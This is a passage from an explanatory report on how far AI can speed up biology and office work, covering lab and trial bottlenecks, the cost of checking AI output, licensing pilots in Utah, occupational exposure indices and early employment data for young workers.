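| Share of time that can't be shortened | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
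| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A software project may resemble the bottom row, where better AI keeps producing gains. In the 60% row, almost all the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that AI does not change the slow ones. It also measures only time, not the success rate. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI helped companies choose better candidates and the figure rose to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although no trial would be shorter.

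### Predicting and designing proteins

Biology's best-known AI success, predicting the shapes of proteins, came in a digital task with plentiful data and a reliable test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 researchers had deposited about 170,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP had given entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters knew but had not yet published, so entrants couldn't look up the answers.

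In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicted the position of a protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The model learned quickly because laboratories had already done the slow work of determining the structures it trained on. At an illustrative $100,000 each, the roughly 170,000 structures in the archive would have cost about $17 billion.

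In 2022 DeepMind and its partners published AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Newer models predict the shape of a protein together with the molecules it binds to, and others design new proteins.

General-purpose models can now operate these specialist tools. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, as many drugs do. Specialists usually need weeks or months per target. Claude worked for 24 or 48 hours with almost no human help, and two outside companies then made and tested its 1,320 designs. They found that 354 designs bound to their targets, and that 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound.

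The best version of the process had a success rate of 35%, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. If each design had the same independent chance of working, a researcher would need to test 35 designs at a 12.5% success rate for a 99% chance of at least one binder, but only 11 at 35%. Testing fewer designs saves money but very little time, because the laboratory tests them all at once and still takes weeks. Success rates also varied widely between targets, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind.

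pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* adds that Claude could see earlier contest entries for four of the six targets on which Anthropic compared it with human contestants, although its instructions told it not to start from existing binders. And a protein that binds is only the beginning of a drug, which must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and improve the patient's health.

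### Laboratories where AI chooses the experiments

In these protein tests, Claude did not receive the laboratory results, so it couldn't improve its designs. Other projects return the results to the model and let it choose the next experiment.

*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes a series of automated experiments. GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next round. Over six rounds it tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. This was close to an ideal case for automation because the method uses machinery extracted from cells, so nothing had to grow during the tests, and a machine could measure the amount of protein in each mixture.

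Bricken gave Patel the example of a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, which had read a large amount of medical literature and proposed laboratory experiments that people carried out. After several rounds, they found that ripasudil, a drug doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, showed promise as a treatment for a common cause of blindness in old age. The experiments used cells, and only a trial can show whether the drug helps patients.

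Anthropic has opened its own biology laboratory. The laboratory's first announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory methods. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases.

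Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed for training runs, the tokens would cost about $3,200. The agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

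One candidate came from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Next to the enzyme's gene, Claude found a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. A conventional search program flags only features its programmers listed in advance, but Yoon and colleagues say Claude found these repeats by reading the DNA directly.

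The search took less than a day, and people then did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats while infecting bacteria, but have not shown that the enzyme is active. The system's function was still unknown when Anthropic updated its announcement on October 28, five weeks after publishing it.

Credit for the discovery is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a team member, said they had studied the enzymes for four years, and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what they shared. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could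 not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

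Mestre said the Copenhagen team had known about the repeats for more than a year, yet it hadn't published anything about the system. If so, noticing the repeats was probably not the slow step.

### A drug trial and a diagnosis

The development of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, illustrates the formula over a whole project. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months.

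*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of whether the drug helps people with the disease, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 among the 17 on the placebo. The margins of error were wide, from 11 to 186 for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small to show reliably how well the drug works.

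On September 9, 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* calls this the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, which would put it in 2029 or 2030, more than ten years after the project began. Choosing and designing the molecule would account for about 14% of that time. Even if AI had done it instantly, the whole project would have sped up by a factor of less than 1.2.

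Diagnosing recorded cases is a very different medical task. In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), by Microsoft AI, reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

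Unlike in a drug trial, the correct diagnosis in a recorded case is already known, a program can reset the case to the moment the patient arrived, and a thousand copies of an AI system can examine the same patient at once. Microsoft's earlier version of the test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), used 304 published cases. A language model held each file and revealed a finding only when the system asked for it. If the system ordered a test that the original doctors hadn't, the language model made up a plausible result.

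Made-up test results work for diagnosis because the disease is already fixed and the results only have to be consistent with it. They wouldn't work for treatment, because a record contains what happened to a patient on one drug, and nobody knows what would have happened on another.

### How far intelligence could shorten the rest

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, makes the best-known case that AI could speed up biology enormously despite these delays. Amodei borrowed from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding more of one input. For example, an air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposed asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. For biology, he named the speed of cells and animals, the shortage of clean data, the complexity of living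 things, and the rules on human trials.

He nonetheless guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as CRISPR or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries also could have come earlier. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

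Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, is more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest tasks limit the overall pace. In its main example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. By Amdahl's law, infinitely capable machines would then make research 1.5 times as fast. Jones gets 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5) because, in his model, the money no longer spent on machines also pays for 1.5 times as much work on the remaining tasks. If AI could take over only half of what machines do, because laboratories would still need microscopes and centrifuges, the figure would be 1.44.

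For much of physical biology, even 2.25 is too high. With extra money, a lab can hire more technicians and fill more dishes, but it can't make a mouse age faster. Amdahl's law is more accurate for stages like that.

Jones finds larger gains when AI also takes over researchers' own tasks. If AI did a quarter of those tasks infinitely well, progress could be up to 4 times faster. A tenfold increase would require AI to take over about half of them, and at 90% the limit would be 225 times. He therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few. In his view, AlphaFold by itself did little to speed up drug design as a whole.

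Jones's and Amodei's estimates differ partly because Jones calculates the immediate gain from a given set of tasks, while Amodei expects AI to change the set. For example, a new method might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what once required a study in animals, which would shrink the slow share of the work. Amodei's history of CRISPR supports this, but it covers discoveries chosen because they worked. Jones gives a counterexample from economics, his own field. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced nearly that fast.

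Running experiments in parallel can also save time, but it works less well when each one depends on the last. If each experiment takes a week and has two possible results, and the result determines what to try next, three in a row take three weeks. A laboratory could finish in one week by running all seven experiments it might need (1 + 2 + 4), but doing the same for a series of ten would take 1,023 experiments. A scientist or model that can predict the likely results needs far fewer, so intelligence can save some time, though a wrong guess means another round of experiments. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year for a similar reason, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

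Some laboratory delays have little to do with biology. In Anthropic's chemistry test, Claude analysed the raw data from two instruments in 23 and 19 minutes. The contract laboratory's report came four days after the first measurement, although its staff needed only about two minutes of hands-on work for each spectrum from one of the instruments. Much of the delay was probably queueing. Anyone applying the formula should therefore not assume that every slow stage has a fixed length.

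Clinical trials are harder to shorten. Amodei blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, which makes sense because smaller effects take more patients to detect. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. In Pfizer's trial, 162 of the 170 counted cases were in the placebo group, so the benefit was obvious. But the virus was spreading fast enough to produce those cases within months. A drug that prevents dementia would need a long trial however well it worked, because dementia develops slowly.

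Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, is less hopeful than Amodei about trials. He told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI can't speed them up, though it can cut the time needed to prepare a study report from days to minutes. Anthropic has since started its own search for drugs against neglected diseases, and R&D World noted that Kauderer-Abrams did not say what the company would do with promising candidates.

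Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion titled *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he lists can't be sped up or avoided. This objection is hard to refute because nobody can list methods that don't exist yet, but it isn't a reason to expect any particular method soon.

The most ambitious way around the bottlenecks would be to simulate cells, and eventually patients, accurately enough to replace many experiments. Biology would then become a largely digital task, with instant resets and a program to score each attempt. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested an early version of this idea in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used seven deep-learning models to predict how cells respond when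 scientists change the activity of one or two genes. For pairs of genes, none of the models did better than adding up the effects of each gene on its own.

Newer models may well have improved on that, but developers still need data from real cells to train and check them. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million possible pairs, and each pair may behave differently in a liver cell than in a nerve cell. AlphaFold's developers could draw on decades of finished experiments, but laboratories still have to run most of the experiments needed to simulate cells.

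## What it costs to check AI's work on the job

Much of the work in biology requires waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. Office work rarely does, but a firm that gives a task to AI still has to check whether each result is good enough to use. For some tasks, checking costs more than having a person do the work.

### Checking to teach and checking to protect

Firms check a model's work on the job so that mistakes don't reach customers, and this can be expensive even for tasks that were cheap to check in training. In training, a developer can score hundreds of attempts at a tax return against one correct version, and the model learns from the scores. A real client's return has no correct version to compare with, so an accountant has to go through each client's papers again.

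Some work is easy to check on the job but hard to check automatically during training. A café owner can see at a glance whether a logo suits the café, but no program can reliably score the thousands of logos a model would draw in training.

Checking AI's work on the job also has to be more accurate than checking it during training. A model can still learn from a verifier that makes occasional random mistakes, but an accountant who missed a tenth of the incorrect tax returns would leave clients with penalties to pay.

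### A model with two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, sort all work by two costs, the cost of having AI do a task and the cost of having a person verify the result:

Cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

Cost to verify = w × t / S

- H is the task's complexity, roughly how many variables a good answer depends on.
- K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data, such as a firm's own records.
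- w is the wage of the person who verifies the work.
- t is the feedback delay, the time before anyone can see whether the work was right.
- S is the verifier's experience.

In the model, a firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the work when checking costs less than the most it would pay for a check. These two boundaries create four zones, and the table adds illustrative examples.

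| | A person can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone: expense claims | Runaway Risk Zone: advice on entering a new market |
| AI costs more than a person | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: comforting a patient |

More computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right-hand column to the left, because checking depends on human time.

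Slow feedback raises the cost of checking. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a young company may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because the person who approved the work is responsible for any mistakes not yet found. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee how the work will turn out, but experts are scarce. If someone with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times the rate, each check costs 50% more.

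The formula overestimates the cost of checking some tasks. A lawyer can review a simple lease in an hour and will charge for an hour, even if a flaw would take five years to surface. The model is also theoretical, so it is more useful for showing which way costs move than for predicting when firms will automate a task.

Catalini and colleagues expect experts to become scarcer because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it early in their careers, and firms automate that routine work first. In the simplest version of their model, long-run experience equals the amount of practice divided by the rate at which skill fades. If AI takes over half of junior staff's routine work and nothing replaces the practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Senior staff also help to automate their own work, because their corrections become training data.

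A second AI can check the work cheaply, but models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Suppose a model gets 5% of contracts wrong. A checker that misses one mistake in ten leaves 0.5% of the contracts wrong, while one that shares the model's blind spots and misses six in ten leaves 3%. Catalini and colleagues assume this problem is severe, though its severity would depend on the models and the task.

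Catalini and colleagues conclude that people's capacity to verify AI's work will limit the economic gains from AI more than any shortage of intelligence will. Firms will be tempted to skip the checks because they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm. The researchers recommend tools that make AI's work easier to inspect, simulated practice for junior staff, and liability rules that make firms pay for the damage they cause.

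Catalini and colleagues count a check as work for machines if a program can do it, as with a unit test. Firms can therefore also reduce their need for experts by automating checks. If a firm can write down exactly what makes an invoice correct, a program can replace the person who checks invoices against those rules.

### When automation pays

For a single job, using AI is worthwhile when:

model cost + checking time × wage + chance of a missed error × loss < cost of a person doing the job

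Suppose a job takes a person five hours at $80 an hour, for a total of $400, and AI does it for $5. If someone paid the same rate spends an hour checking the result, and there is still a 2% chance of a mistake that costs $2,000, the expected total is $5 + $80 + $40 = $125. If the check takes four hours and the same 2% chance applies to a $20,000 mistake, the expected total is $5 + $320 + $400 = $725, which is more than the $400 it costs without AI.

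| | $2,000 loss | $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of checking | $125 | $485 |
| Four hours of checking | $365 | $725 |

Cheaper computing hardly changes these figures. If the model were free, the $725 job would still cost $720.

The comparison so far assumes that people make no mistakes. If the person also had a 2% chance of causing the $20,000 loss, the expected cost of the human job would be $800, and AI would be cheaper even with four hours of checking. A firm therefore needs to know how often AI makes costly mistakes compared with its own staff. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide, and Narayanan said in his conversation with Cotra that his research group was working on ways to measure reliability separately from capability.

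The same arithmetic shows when a firm will skip the check. Suppose an hour of checking costs $80 and lowers the chance of a costly mistake from 10% to 2%. The check prevents 8% of the loss on average, so it saves the firm money only if the firm would lose more than $1,000 from a mistake. If a mistake would cost $20,000 but the firm would bear only $900 of that, the firm saves money by not checking, even though the check would prevent an average loss of $1,600, mostly to other people. Catalini and colleagues worry about this temptation, and it is why liability rules affect how safely firms use AI.

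### Why a job is more than its tasks

Most jobs combine many tasks, and a firm still needs the person until AI or somebody else can do all of them. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people work with AI, explains in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, how a single bottleneck can keep people in a process that AI can mostly do. AI may be poor at one step, or an institution may work at its own speed, as when a drug regulator requires human review. Sometimes AI does nearly everything better than people but can't handle a few unusual cases.

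Mollick illustrates unusual cases with a study of systematic reviews, which gather the research on a medical question and combine the results. In two days, researchers used AI to redo 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews. They estimated that people would have needed about 12 work-years. Mollick writes that the AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of errors, but the process still needed a person.

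The study supports his accuracy figures. According to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the system, otto-SR, identified 96.7% of the relevant articles, compared with 81.7% for human researchers. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the humans.

However, people did more than handle rare cases. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, an otto-SR web page with the original abstract, describes the models as working "autonomously". In the revised abstract, the researchers explain that two people reviewed every discrepancy and that people verified the AI's screening and data extraction before the final analyses.

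The figure of 12 work-years also needs qualification. Cao's 2026 conference abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* repeats it but describes a system that automates only the two most labour-intensive tasks. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) relays an objection that Justin Clark of Bond University made in *Nature*. Clark pointed out that people still had to design the review, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data and write up the results. The researchers have since had otto-SR judge risk of bias too.

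Under Amdahl's law, the work that isn't automated limits the overall speed-up. Replacing 12 work-years with two days would be a speed-up of about 1,500 times. But if screening and extraction took 70% of the hours in a review, automating them so that they took no time would make the whole review only 3.3 times as fast.

Bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. Mollick describes how AI could summarise a book well long before it could make attractive slides about it. Then Google released a much better image model, and AI could quickly produce whole presentations. Mollick still doubts that this replaces consultants, who also have to win many people's agreement and work out an organisation's unwritten rules. Narayanan expects jobs to adjust similarly, with people spending more time on whatever AI can't yet do.

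### Licences and liability

The law can require a person even when AI is good enough and cheap enough to work alone. American laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. In January 2026, Utah allowed a chatbot from the company Doctronic to start renewing existing prescriptions, under a programme that lets officials waive state rules for promising technology. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician has to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that about 10% are sampled after that.

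About three months after the launch of Utah's Doctronic prescription refill programme, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked officials in March to halt the programme.

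A newer Utah pilot goes further and lets AI from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
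| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives slightly different details, with one physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. It adds that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

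If each review took a physician four minutes at $150 an hour, checking would cost $20 per prescription in the first stage and about $1 in the third. Patients pay as little as $4.99 a month, so the business probably depends on reaching the third stage.

Relaxing the checks safely requires many cases. If none of n patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, that is 1 in 167, which may be acceptable for acne creams, whose risks doctors already know well. For a riskier treatment, showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 patients, none of whom were seriously harmed.

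State approval may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

Professional rules can have a similar effect without a licence. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that Cochrane and three similar organisations issued a joint statement in November 2025 reminding reviewers that they remain responsible for whatever AI produces. Cochrane lets its authors use AI tools if they can show that the review is still rigorous. Authors who are responsible for a review have good reason to check it, even if the AI usually makes fewer mistakes than they do.

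Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how much such delays matter. Cotra accepts that automating every job would have to wait for the most cautious fields, such as medicine and law, but thinks AI could have dramatic effects inside AI companies long before that. Narayanan expects changes in the rest of the economy to take decades whatever happens in those companies. Utah's experience supports Narayanan on prescriptions, but much office work, including most programming, needs no licence.

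### What robots share with office work

Liability and regulation also apply to robots, often more strictly because their mistakes can injure people. California's freeway ban on Waymo's cars is one example.

Expert checking is expensive mainly for office work. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt or cleaned a room. If a hotel pays $12 to have a room cleaned, and a supervisor who earns $30 an hour spends a minute checking it, that adds 50 cents, or about 4%. In the worked comparison, by contrast, checking cost between 20% and 80% as much as having a person do the job. Mistakes in physical work also tend to show up sooner than flaws in a contract. There are exceptions, such as faulty wiring, which an inspector has to find before a builder closes up the wall.

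Robots are harder to supervise than AI doing office work in one respect. A firm can hold an AI's letter or payment until somebody approves it, but nobody can approve every movement of a robot lifting a patient out of bed. Someone has to watch the robot closely enough to step in, or it has to be reliable on its own. If each robot needs its own supervisor, the firm saves no labour.

Differences in how hard work is to check could narrow the gap between when office work and some physical work are automated. A hotel can confirm within days that a robot cleans rooms reliably, while an AI that already drafts sound legal advice may still need a lawyer to read and sign every page.

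## Which occupations the argument puts first, and what employment data show

Checking, licences and liability affect when firms hand work over to AI, but the argument about training also implies a ranking of whole occupations. Economists express such rankings as exposure indices, which estimate how much of each occupation's work a technology could do, not how many jobs will be lost.

### From tasks to occupations

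Most indices start from O*NET, the American government's catalogue of job tasks, which rates the importance of each task from 1 to 5. Researchers score every task, then average the scores within each occupation, giving more weight to more important tasks.

In 2024, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published the exposure index that other researchers use most. They judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. In their preferred version, a task scores 1 if a model could do this on its own, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it couldn't. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. Suppose a receptionist writes letters (score 1, importance 4), updates records (score 0.5, importance 5) and greets visitors (score 0, importance 3). The receptionist's exposure is (4 × 1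 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 12, or about 0.54.

A task that takes half as long may still need a person, so this index mixes work that AI could take over with work that it would only speed up. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) came closer to Karpathy's question by estimating how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each task. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, rate 17,951 tasks from O*NET and got usable scores for 17,893. They included the occupation's title with each task because drafting letters, for example, is routine for a legal secretary but often delicate for a chief executive.

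The model first classified each task by whether it needs a physical body. The 43.9% of tasks it classified as needing one scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | Developers can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Observability | The necessary information is in digital form | 5.8 |
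| Variability | One instance of the task is much like another | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and detailed | 5.9 |
| Tool access | A program can operate the tools directly | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The task leaves a product that somebody can grade | 6.6 |

The eight ratings count equally, and a formula converts their average to a scale from 0 to 100:

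Score = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

The average rating of a digital task is about 5.7, which gives a score of 52. Verification is among the lowest-rated dimensions even for digital tasks, which supports Karpathy's caution about office work that no program can score. The list does not include the number of recorded examples, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink assume that developers start from a capable pretrained model.

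Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Travel agents and tax preparers are also in the top ten. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons, housekeeping cleaners and the laboratory technicians who prepare tissue for the microscope. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical jobs average 56, office support 53, business and finance 50, and construction 8.

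This ranking mostly matches that of Eloundou and colleagues, but some jobs differ. Microbiologists, musicians and chief executives rank high on the older index but low on the new one, because their work is partly physical, hard to simulate, or a matter of taste. Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers rank low on the older index because they handle little text, but high on the new one because instruments quickly show whether they have acted correctly. Few regulators would let a model run a nuclear reactor on that basis, so AI may become able to do these jobs early but be adopted for them very late.

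Mental health counsellors also score slightly above the median on the new index, although the scoring instructions give the results of psychotherapy as an example of something experts can't agree on. This is possible because many physical jobs score near zero and the average occupation scores only 29, so a job can rank as fairly trainable without a high score.

### An index built on Moravec's paradox

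Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's evolutionary argument into scores. The index has four factors: how much people differ in their ability at a task, how much tacit knowledge it takes, how much data exists, and how much better the brain's way of learning it is than a neural network's. Three language models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each factor. Schaal averaged the ratings and counted each occupation's core tasks twice.

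Management, the sciences, and a group covering technology, engineering and mathematics ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. Among individual occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, but Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that exposure rises with pay only up to the eighth of ten wage groups and then falls slightly.

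The most useful disagreement between the two indices is about managers. Schaal's index puts management first, partly because good managers are so much better than average ones. On the other index, executives score lowest of all seniority levels because they make long chains of decisions whose results nobody can check quickly. Evolution and verifiability therefore lead to different forecasts for management, as they did for novel writing. Developers' progress on management tasks would help show which factor matters more.

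Schaal's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so one index accounts for about half the variation in the other. Schaal regards this as support for the method and notes that the ranking also matches Erdil's predictions, but that match is weak evidence because the ratings use Erdil's own criteria. One of the three models returned usable ratings only about 60% of the time. It also tended to rate any job with "technician" in its title as exposed, which probably explains why pharmacy technicians reached the top five. Schaal is also inconsistent about whether jobs that need more tacit knowledge pay more or less.

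### A lag that the indices assume

None of this is good evidence that AI will reach office work before physical work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink deliberately exclude robots because they study training environments that exist in software, and that exclusion puts construction at the bottom of their list.

Dishwashing shows how much the rule matters. Suppose it had been given the eight ratings as digital tasks are, with 9 each for verification, feedback and tangibility, 8 each for variability and decision depth, 7 for observability, 3 for simulability and 1 for tool access. Its average would be 6.75 and its score 64, above the average digital task and not far below tax preparation. Those ratings are invented but not absurd, because anyone can see whether a plate is clean. The reasons for expecting robots to lag are the shortage of recordings and the cost of practice, and the index measures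 neither for physical work.

The same rule explains much of the agreement between indices. Across all tasks, the scores of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have a correlation of 0.91 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation drops to 0.38, and it is slightly negative when Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings are used instead of their GPT-4 ratings. The indices separate physical work from office work in similar ways, but they rank office tasks quite differently.

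Other indices also build in a lag for physical work. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, rate AI's ability at 0 for physical strength and 0.1 for manual dexterity before they calculate anything. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions and finds that those published since 2021 give physical occupations less exposure than analytical, artistic or entrepreneurial ones.

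*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) covers machines of every kind, not only AI. A language model judged, for 18,797 tasks in 124 countries, whether existing technology could economically take over a meaningful share of the work. The share of tasks exposed in this way ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In rich countries, machines that do physical work account for about a quarter of the exposed tasks, roughly the same share as software that follows fixed rules. The scores for physical automation also tend to be higher in countries whose factories use more robots, which is a better test of the scores than agreement with another index. Physical work is therefore exposed to automation too, but AI is less often central to that automation, most of which resembles welding robots that repeat stored movements.

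Most of these studies used language models to do the scoring, which adds uncertainty. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their exercise with two other models and got nearly the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. But they also cite Yin and colleagues, who gave the Eloundou instructions to three leading models and found that pairs of models agreed on only 57% to 73% of tasks. The models' average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Even when models agree, they may share the same mistakes, such as judging a task by how its description sounds.

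### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records don't depend on a model's rating of a job, although researchers still use the indices to group workers. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues released in August 2025. They reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13% in the most exposed American occupations relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms.

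In a revision a year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divide occupations into fifths by the Eloundou index. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11%, while the number in the other three grew about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 versus 1.10 times its starting level).

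That figure isn't adjusted for firms, so it can't be fairly compared with the 13% figure from 2025. On the new measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and has since grown by four percentage points. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The missing jobs are therefore at most slightly more than 1% of all jobs in the sample. Base pay has hardly diverged. Young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them, so the shortfall comes from slower hiring.

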